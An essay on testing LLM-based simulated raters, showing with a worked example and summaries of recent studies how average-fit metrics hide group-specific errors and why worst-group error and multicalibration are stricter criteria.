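# Worst-group accuracy and multicalibration as tests of simulated human raters

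## Simulated raters and the usual test of average fit

A simulated rater is a model, usually a large language model, that predicts the rating a person or a kind of person would give to an item. The item can be an essay, a chatbot's answer, a social media post or a survey question. The rating can be a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers. Researchers and companies increasingly use simulated ratings in place of human ones because they are faster and cheaper to collect.

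It is hard to tell whether a simulated rater is good enough for this, because a question like "is this reply harmful?" has no answer key apart from what people think. The usual test is to collect real ratings for a sample of items, withhold them from the model, have the model predict them, and compute one number for how well the predictions match over the whole sample. Any such number measures average fit. Calderon, Reichart and Dror observed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that many studies skip even this test.

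### What people use them for

The most familiar use of simulated raters is scoring the output of other models. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real professional tasks, experts from each occupation compared pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI therefore also trained a grading model to imitate the experts' comparisons.

Other simulated raters stand in for annotators, the people who label texts so that researchers can count things in them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same coding instructions for texts from 14 political science studies. Some social scientists go further and simulate survey respondents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the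 researcher gives the model a person's age, gender and education, presents a question or experimental scenario, and asks how this type of person would respond.

The highest-stakes use of simulated raters is probably training AI assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built models that play the user in a conversation with an assistant and privately rate each of its replies from 1 to 5. They then trained an assistant to earn high ratings from one of these simulated users. On a separate benchmark, the share of task requirements that the assistant met rose from about 29% to 41%. But if a simulated rater used this way is wrong about some people, the assistant learns to give replies that those people would not rate highly.

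Two papers describe similar ideas for Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on X. *Supernotes* (2024) trains a "simulated jury" on 2.1 million real ratings to predict how individual users would rate a note. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes predicting the ratings of diverse types of users and using those predictions to reward a note-writing model.

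### Measures of average fit

For yes-or-no ratings, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted rating equals the human one. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), compared 13 studies that reported agreement with experts and found rates from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. High accuracy is easy to reach when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so many researchers correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed on the same texts to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Cohen's kappa applies the same idea to two raters.

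For scores on a scale, researchers tend to report a correlation or the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. Naous and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people's ratings of 909 conversations. The simulated user they later used in training had a rank correlation of 0.38 with those ratings.

Some simulated raters predict the distribution of a population's answers. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) scored these predictions by total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They rescaled the distance so that 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than giving every answer equal probability, then averaged the scores over thousands of test cases. The best of the 45 models they tested scored 40.8.

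The Brier score suits models that give a probability for a yes-or-no rating. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person says yes and 0.64 if the person says no. Calibration is a different property, which holds when people say yes in a fraction v of the cases to which the model assigns probability v.

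### The disagreement floor

None of these numbers means much until one knows how far people disagree with each other. Suppose a share p of some set of people call a response harmful, and the simulated rater predicts the probability q for each of them. A share p of the outcomes then costs (1 − q)² and the rest cost q², so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so no prediction can reduce it. This term is the disagreement floor, which exists because people in the same group rate the same item differently. The remaining term, (q − p)², is the excess error, and only this part is due to the model. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) makes the same split, calling the excess error epistemic loss and the floor irreducible loss. For accuracy, the best possible predictor gives the most common answer, so the floor is one minus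 that answer's share, as Inoshita sets out in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026).

The floor is harder to estimate from real data. Inoshita used texts with between three and four annotators each, and with seven emotion categories the estimated floor on the error rate ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, depending on the statistical method. Correlations have a similar limit. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between a classifier's output and people's average safety rating of an image. But with about seven rather inconsistent ratings per image, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.74.

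As a shortcut, most researchers compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a more recent benchmark of professional tasks, the figures were 96.2% and 99.8%. The comparison puts a raw score in context. Nakamura and colleagues found that all but the oldest of their models reached an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders on the seven tasks where people agreed more, and only 0.29 to 0.44 on the other seven. Agreement among the humans also fell, from 0.61 to 0.28, so we can learn little about the models from most of the drop.

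Two statistical tests compare models with human annotators more rigorously than an accuracy figure alone. Calderon and colleagues leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model matches the remaining annotators as well as the omitted annotator did. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human label per item with the model's label and check that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a small margin. In their experiments, language models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. The test still compares the model with the pool as a whole, and Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators.

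### An example with four kinds of rater

A small invented case makes this concrete. Raters judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and they differ by region and age. (Real data of this sort exist: for *DICES Dataset* (2023), raters from different demographic groups judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and Omar and colleagues measured an alpha of just 0.20 among them.)

Here, a group is a set of rater-item pairs defined by features of the rater, the item or both. "All ratings by older people" is a group, and so is "all ratings of medical answers by people in the North". Groups may overlap. A cell is a group defined by a full combination of attributes, so two regions and two age bands give four cells. Three simulated raters, F, O and C, each predict the probability that a rater in a given cell says "harmful".

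| Cell | Share of raters | True share saying "harmful" | F | O | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-younger | 40% | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| North-older | 10% | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| South-younger | 10% | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| South-older | 40% | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

F gives everyone the overall rate, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. O gets the direction right in every cell but exaggerates. C gives each cell's true rate.

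The disagreement floor is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in every cell. C has no excess error, so its Brier score is 0.21. O is off by 0.25 everywhere, which adds 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725. F is off by 0.08 for 80% of raters and by 0.32 for the other 20%, which adds 0.8 × 0.0064 + 0.2 × 0.1024 = 0.0256, for a total of 0.2356.

For accuracy, a prediction above 0.5 counts as "harmful". F never predicts "harmful", so it is right for the 62% of raters who did not give that answer. O and C both pick the majority answer in each cell and are right 70% of the time, the highest accuracy possible from region and age alone.

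| Simulated rater | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2356 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| O | 0.2725 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The three measures disagree on the order. F beats O on the Brier score but loses to it on accuracy. O ties with C on accuracy because only the side of 0.5 matters. Mean absolute error against individual ratings ranks O above C, even though O exaggerates the true probabilities and C matches them. Correlation can't separate O from C either, because their predictions rise and fall exactly in step and so correlate equally well with anything. Of these measures, only the Brier score ranks C alone at the top, since by the formula above the excess error is zero only when q equals p.

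The comparison with human agreement that GDPval and MKA use fails in a more surprising way, because it scores F, a model that never calls the response harmful, above the humans. Two raters drawn at random from this population agree with probability 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, while F agrees with a random rater 62% of the time. Inoshita notes the general point, which goes back to earlier simulations, that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance. Correcting for chance would lower F's score to zero, but two raters drawn at random would also score zero.

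F also gets the overall share of "harmful" ratings exactly right, so it works well for anyone who wants only that share. But anyone who used it to compare younger and older people in the North would find no difference, when the real gap is 40 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues stress that in social science, errors that are small on average can still ruin an estimate if they are correlated with the variable under study. They cite a simulation in which model-generated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression using those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

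### Why a small group barely moves the average

The overall error is an average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. If C predicted 0.3 in the North-older cell, where the truth is 0.7, and its other predictions stayed the same, its accuracy in that cell would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66. The cell's Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.37, but the overall score would rise only from 0.21 to 0.226, which is still better than F's.

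The error in one group can grow much larger with little effect on the overall score. Suppose the spoiled model predicts 0 for older people in the North, giving no chance that any of them objects to a response that 70% of them call harmful. The Brier score in the cell is now 0.70. The overall score is 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.259, which is still better than that of O, whose predictions at least favor the majority view in every group. In general, if a model has no excess error elsewhere, an overall excess error of 0.01 is consistent with an excess of 0.1 in a group with a 10% share, or 0.5 in a group with a 2% share.

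Comparisons with real raters suggest that this also happens in practice, and Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini warn in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) that a model matching the aggregate may diverge from every group within it. Two stricter criteria already exist. Worst-group error, from distributionally robust learning, is the largest expected error over a stated list of groups. Multicalibration, from algorithmic fairness, requires calibration within every group on such a list at once. Whether either or both should replace average fit as the test for simulated raters depends largely on what each guarantees and how many human ratings it takes to check, since people turned to simulated raters to avoid collecting those ratings.

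## What comparisons with real raters show about hidden group errors

Santurkar and colleagues in 2023 and Bisbee and colleagues in 2024 found that GPT models gave a narrower range of opinions than real people and misstated the views of some groups. These findings raised the worry that good average fit can conceal errors about particular groups. Omar and colleagues illustrated their warning about smaller groups by simulating a pool of annotators in which a larger and a smaller group disagreed. A model that followed the larger group passed their test at high rates, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

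Researchers have also compared simulated raters with real people group by group. They have mostly found errors that don't show up in an overall score, but the affected groups differ between studies, and some of the most striking gaps are based on data from few people.

### When a demographic profile makes the ratings worse

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether putting a demographic profile in the prompt, such as telling the model that it is a Black woman, brings its ratings closer to those of the real group. They had 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) rate how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are, and how intimate tweets are, and compared the results with 43,402 human ratings. Twelve of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. The other eleven were base models, which have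 only learned to predict text.

All three tasks use a five-point scale. For each text and group, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the shares of the group's members who gave each rating. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is like the total variation distance but multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of scale points it travels. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so they defined

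alignment = 1 − (earth mover's distance) / 4,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale.

One of the Reddit comments shows why they did not compare only average ratings. Four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the earth mover's distance between them is one point on the rating scale. A model that predicted only the average would look equally good for both groups.

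Occhipinti and colleagues measured the effect of the profile as a model's alignment with a group when the prompt named that group, minus its alignment when the prompt had no profile. Averaged over groups, the profile made almost no difference to the alignment of instruction-tuned models. Five of the twelve improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

The average hid gains for some groups and losses for others. Profiles moved instruction-tuned models closer to White raters and to men, and further from women and from Black and Asian raters. The losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its alignment with Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its alignment with Black women by 0.087. A loss of 0.074 is like moving 30% of the probability one scale point further from the group's real ratings. The 95% interval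 for Black women runs from 0.051 to 0.132, so we can be fairly sure that the profile lowered alignment, but much less sure by how much. On intimacy, the only reliable loss was 0.018, for Black annotators, and on politeness no minority profile lowered alignment.

Occhipinti and colleagues then measured how far each profile shifted the model's average rating and compared that shift with the real group's difference from raters overall. If profiles worked as intended, the two numbers would match. The table gives some of the results for instruction-tuned models, on a rating scale from 0 to 1.

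| Task and profile | Group's real difference from all raters | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models rated offensiveness as if women took more offense than other people, but the women in the data rated almost exactly at the average. The models also exaggerated a real difference for Black raters. Their politeness ratings for Asian raters shifted in the wrong direction.

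Part of this has little to do with groups, though. On offensiveness, profiles mostly raised instruction-tuned models' ratings and moved them further from the human ones, and the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more alignment the model lost (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58, so raising them improved the match. But only 5 of 11 profiles shifted politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differs. So a lower error for some group doesn't show that a model has learned anything about that group, since its ratings may just have moved closer to everyone's.

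Each text also had only about six ratings, and many had only one from a Black or Asian annotator. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept a single rating per group for each text, the gaps between groups that they had measured without any profile shrank, so they report which groups the models match best but do not interpret the size of the gaps. The harm from the profiles remained when they resampled the annotators.

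### A simulation that fits everyone except conservatives

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which traits go with which answers, something social scientists often want to learn from a survey. Their data came from 1,466 South Koreans who, in May 2020, rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They used data from 74 of these people to build several simulated raters, then tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392. A small language model that they had trained further on data from the 74 performed best.

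Choi and colleagues scored each person's discernment, which is the average rating given to the true claims minus the average given to the false ones. They then calculated how strongly discernment correlates with each of twelve traits, such as age, education and trust in intuition, once among the real people and once among the simulated ones. This gives twelve pairs of correlations, real (x) and simulated (y). They summarized the match with Lin's concordance coefficient,

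concordance = 2 cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²],

which equals 1 only if every simulated correlation is the same as the real one. An ordinary correlation would also give full marks to a simulation that doubled every relation.

The table shows concordance, with 95% intervals, for the whole sample and some of the groups. The column after concordance gives the earth mover's distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment, and the last gives the average error in a person's predicted discernment.

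| Group | People | Concordance | Distance between distributions | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 (0.00 to 0.65) | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.91) | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Ages 55 to 69 | 434 | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.80) | 0.18 | 0.61 |
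| Men | 719 | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.93) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Women | 673 | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.85) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Concordance falls from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives, but the mean absolute error is 0.61 in both cases. Computing this error for every political group would not have revealed the drop, so breaking results down by group helps only if the error measure fits the simulation's intended use.

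The distances show a different problem. The simulated distribution is closer to the real one for the whole sample than for any of the three political groups, which suggests that errors in different groups partly cancel when one pools them. (Small samples inflate this distance somewhat, so I wouldn't lean on the exact figures.)

The result for conservatives is uncertain. Its interval lies entirely below the one for the whole sample but overlaps with the one for liberals. With 215 people, each real correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, and this noise would lower the concordance of even a faithful simulation. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, because Choi and colleagues trained the model only once. They call the gaps between groups "suggestive", which seems right.

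### A mean over group errors is still an average

Computing the error in each group and then averaging these errors stops large groups from dominating, but it is not enough to solve the problem. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an invented example.

Three groups of equal size, A, B and C, answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average answers are 4, 5 and 6, with the same spread within each group. Three models simulate them. The first gives every group the pooled distribution of all three, which erases the differences between groups. The second keeps the groups in the right order but moves their averages apart, to 3.34, 5 and 6.66, and narrows the spread within each group. The third swaps B's and C's answers. All three models reproduce the pooled distribution exactly, so they would score perfectly on any test of the overall distribution.

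The errors within groups look like this, where the error is the earth mover's distance divided by its maximum:

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences erased | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B and C swapped | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The mean error is about 0.07 in each case, although a researcher using the first model would conclude that the groups agree, and one using the third would rank them wrongly. The largest error would separate the second model from the others, but it would be the same for the first and third.

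Da Silva and colleagues therefore add two measures based on the distances between groups. Adaptability is the typical distance between two groups in the model divided by the typical distance in the survey. It is 0 for the first model, 1.67 for the second and 1 for the third. Structure measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in the model and the survey. It is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with negative values counted as 0. The second model scores 1 on structure and the other two score 0.

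They then applied these measures to real data from the World Values Survey, using questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 cells by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included six open-weight ones, versions of these that they had trained further on German or Mexican survey answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In total, they tested 164 combinations of model, question and method of extracting answers.

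Accuracy (one minus the mean error over cells) had a median of 0.832, and structure had a median of 0.060. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. A baseline that gave every cell the same average answer matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 combinations, so a model could score well on accuracy without predicting any of the differences between cells.

These numbers may make the models look worse than they are. The baseline used the survey's own average, which the models had to estimate. The cells also average only about 39 respondents each, so some of the differences between them are sampling noise, and even a perfect model would score below 1 on structure. The main lesson still holds, because the accuracy score looked respectable even though it weighted all the cells equally.

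Training a model to fit a population better on average did not fix its errors on groups either. Within Mexico, training on Mexican answers raised the score for how closely the models' average answer matched the survey's by 0.038, but a combined score for accuracy, adaptability and structure fell by 0.010. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of simulating ten groups on 193 survey questions and found a similar split. Training on text written by members of a group matched answers to individual questions better. Putting the group in the prompt reproduced how answers to different questions go together slightly better, though neither method came close to the human pattern.

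### Exaggerated groups and flattened groups

Errors about group differences can be large enough to change a practical decision. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a person's demographic details and asked how that person would answer 10 questions from the US General Social Survey, or 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used half of the real respondents to build a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

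On the US survey, when the models gave probabilities for each answer, their overall distributions nearly matched the human ones. But none of them predicted individuals better than the lookup table. The best one tied with it at 59%, while a simple statistical model fitted to the same demographic details reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, the models were right 17% to 28% of the time, compared with about 39% for the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap.

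*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) makes a related point about good overall distributions. Asking a model about the population directly, with no simulated people at all, beat panels of simulated people in all nine matched comparisons. (Its authors have a commercial interest in simulated panels.)

The models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark also greatly exaggerated the influence of demographics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues calculated how often this would mislead a team looking for the group with the most extreme attitude. When giving single answers, Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of cases on the US survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. In 28% of the World Values Survey cases, it also showed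 a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real groups differed by 10 or less.

Some of this exaggeration may come from small samples, which make groups look more different than they are. The models' figures rest on about 100 simulated respondents per question, while the human figures come from the full surveys. With 100 people in seven political categories, chance alone would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation. The median excess on the US survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance could account for a good part of it, but not for a figure of 67%. The rate of wrong picks also includes cases where the real groups are nearly tied and the mistake would matter little.

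In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found the opposite distortion, with models making groups look more alike than they are. They tested 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on US survey respondents, and gave the models each person's demographic details and answers to eight other questions. The models kept group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were worst for groups defined by religion or ethnic origin.

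The two results are compatible because the models had different information. A model that sees only demographics has nothing else to base its answer on, so it tends to give people with the same profile the same answer. A model that also sees their earlier answers can tell them apart. The direction of the error also depends on the question. In da Silva and colleagues' data, models without extra training understated group differences in 43 of 52 combinations, and overstated them only on religious attendance and trust. Correcting simulated raters by shrinking or stretching all group differences would therefore be a mistake.

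Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in the common check of whether a simulation reproduces known group differences. They gave models a real person's earlier answers with the profile of a randomly chosen respondent. The simulated group differences followed the profile more than the person. So a model can pass the check by reacting to the label "Republican" or "Catholic", even if it poorly predicts what the particular people under that label think.

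### Whose opinions reward models reflect

The simulated raters that developers use to train assistants are often reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models against real survey answers from 60 US demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer to 493 opinion questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with each group's answers. The fit depended more on the reward model than on the group. On a second dataset, the models' fit with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

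But the models largely fitted the same groups best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. If this is right, switching to a reward model with better average fit may leave the same groups with the worst fit. Adding a demographic description to the prompt barely helped.

This evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier and reward scores are not designed to be read as the share of people who hold an opinion. A flat set of probabilities also fits a divided group better than a united one, which could make unrelated models rank groups in a similar order. Elle's reward models fitted people from the American South with less formal education best, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues' models tended to fit White and college-educated raters best when they had no profile.

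*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports another kind of group bias in a more recent reward model. The model scored the same response to prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned, and it gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The experiment has no human ratings for comparison, so it shows that the scores depend on the group but can't show whose preferences they get wrong.

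### Where the gaps were small

The best evidence against substantial group errors comes from Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, and checked how often each label agreed with individual annotators. The estimated probability of agreement stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. The direction of the gaps also varied. The models' labels agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. They concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when using language models to label data.

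How much people disagreed about a text predicted agreement far better than demographics did, as the disagreement floor would lead one to expect.

Brown and colleagues used some of the same offensiveness and politeness ratings as Occhipinti and colleagues, and two differences in method may explain why their results differ. First, Brown and colleagues put no profiles in the prompt, and the largest losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found came from adding them. Without a profile, the gap in alignment between White and Black annotators on offensiveness was only 0.023 on average for instruction-tuned models. Second, Brown and colleagues combined all non-white annotators into one group. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average while Asian annotators were close to the average, so combining them would dilute any error specific to Black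 annotators, just as an overall average does.

Gaps by gender tend to be small across these studies. Occhipinti and colleagues found average differences in alignment below 0.01 between men and women when they used no profiles. Da Silva and colleagues' combined score varied by 0.054 between the sexes, compared with 0.287 between age groups. Choi and colleagues found lower concordance for women than for men, but the intervals overlap.

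Groups can also be defined by the item instead of the rater. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares a model's judgments with human ones for replies to hate speech against different targets. Agreement varied, but no target group had consistently higher or lower agreement across all the qualities judged. Some comparisons use as few as 16 pairs of replies, so they could easily miss a real gap or produce a false one. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that even thirty people per group are too few to support a strong claim in either direction.

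The group that fares worst also changes with the data. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, the groups closest to a model's judgments varied between models on one dataset. On three others, the models' judgments were consistently furthest from those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. A researcher with a new task therefore can't rely on earlier studies to choose which group to check, and has to test a list of groups on ratings for that task.

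## Worst-group error

With a list of groups in hand, a researcher can compute a simulated rater's error in each group and judge the model by the largest one. If R_g is the expected error over the rater-item pairs in group g, then

worst-group error = the maximum of R_g over all groups g on the list.

Any error measure can be used, and most of the examples below use the Brier score. For accuracy, where higher is better, the equivalent is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group on the list. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so a group with 2% of the raters can determine the result.

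### Origin in distributionally robust optimization

The criterion comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field of mathematics about making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The general method is to consider every plausible probability distribution, then choose the option whose highest expected loss across them is smallest.

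The answer depends heavily on which distributions count as plausible. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) showed that, for a broad class of distance measures, an obvious choice, every distribution within some distance of the training data, yields the same classifier that is best for the training data.

Researchers then narrowed the set to changes they could describe. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a language model for the worst mix of topics. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image and text classifiers for the worst mix of groups they had defined in advance. The second method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), amounts to minimizing the worst-group error. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling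 for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists later uses, including choosing the mix of training data for language models and fitting models to the preferences of different groups.

### Why the maximum covers every mixture of groups

Suppose the list has m groups. A mixture draws a rater-item pair from group g with probability q_g, where these probabilities are not negative and sum to 1. The expected error under the mixture is a weighted average of the group errors:

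q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + … + q_mR_m.

Replacing every R_g in this sum with the largest of them makes no term smaller, and because the weights sum to 1, the new total is the largest group error. So no mixture can have a higher expected error than the worst group. The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group reaches that value. The worst expected error over all mixtures therefore equals the largest group error, so checking the m group errors is enough to cover infinitely many possible populations.

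This means that a simulated rater with a Brier score of at most 0.25 in every listed group also has an expected score of at most 0.25 on a panel with twice as many older people, or with none. Average fit gives no such bound, because it describes only the mix of groups in the validation sample.

The bound holds under a covariate shift that changes only the sizes of the groups. If the older raters on the next panel are mostly over 80, or the items are about politics instead of medicine, the error within a group can change, and the old maximum no longer applies.

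### F, O and C by their worst group

In the example from the first section, F predicts the overall rate of 0.38 for everyone, O exaggerates the differences between cells, and C predicts each cell's true rate. F's predictions are off by 0.32 in the North-older and South-younger cells, so its Brier score there is 0.21 + 0.32² = 0.3124. O has the same score in all four cells.

| Simulated rater | Overall Brier score | Worst of the four cells | Worst of North, South, younger, older |
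|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2356 | 0.3124 | 0.2356 |
| O | 0.2725 | 0.2725 | 0.2725 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

F does better than O on average, but O does better when they are compared by their worst cells. F is right for only 30% of raters in its worst cell, compared with 70% for O and C.

Whether F or O is the better choice depends on the panel. If a share s of the raters come from the two cells that F gets badly wrong, F's expected Brier score is 0.2164 + 0.096s. This exceeds O's score only when s is above about 58%, and s is 20% in the original population. Someone who knows that the next panel will look like the last one should still prefer F for its lower expected Brier score. Worst-group error suits people who don't know who will be on the panel, or who care about each group in its own right.

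The last column of the table shows a more troubling case, in which the list contains only single-attribute groups. "North" and "older" are on it, but "older people in the North" is not. In each of these four groups, 80% of raters come from a cell where 30% say "harmful" and 20% come from a cell where 70% do. F's errors average out in the same way in all four, and F beats O again.

Any mixture of these four groups draws exactly 20% of its raters from the cells where F does badly. A panel made up entirely of older northerners is not such a mixture, so the bound on mixtures doesn't apply to it. Whether F passes therefore depends on which groups are listed, and anyone who wants it to pass can choose a coarse list. Listing every cell tends to overstate the worst-group error, because small cells contain few ratings and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

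A worst-group test would also change the result of the simulation by Omar and colleagues, in which a model that followed the larger group of annotators could pass even if it was somewhat noisier than the humans. A model that follows only one group does badly on the other, so its worst-group error is high. To do well on both, a model needs information about which group each rater belongs to.

### Training for the worst group

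Sagawa and colleagues' experiments made worst-group accuracy a standard measure. The models they tested are now old, but the results show how far worst-group accuracy can fall below average accuracy.

Each of their three tasks had a feature that usually predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and contradictions often contain words like "never". Sagawa and colleagues treated each combination of answer and feature as a group. The smallest group in Waterbirds had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

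The table gives accuracy on new data, in percent. "Robust" means trained to minimize the worst-group error.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Robust, usual settings, worst group | Robust, stopped early, worst group | Robust, stopped early, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
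| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

With the usual settings, robust training helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. These neural networks were large enough to memorize their training examples and got at least 99% of them right in every group, so the errors on the small groups appeared only on new data. Because the training error was close to zero in every group, so were its average and maximum, and it hardly mattered which one training minimized.

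Sagawa and colleagues solved this with strong regularization, which keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or penalized large weights. The model then has to make some errors, and the training objective determines which groups those errors fall in. Regularization without the robust objective lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, ordinary training stopped early reached an average accuracy of 93.8%, but only 6.7% in the worst group.

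Developers who train simulated raters on human ratings must measure worst-group error on held-out ratings.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Later work found that much of the benefit comes from balancing the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded examples until all groups were the same size and then trained in the ordinary way. Across four benchmarks, this method averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training on all the data. The method was also about seven times faster than group DRO.

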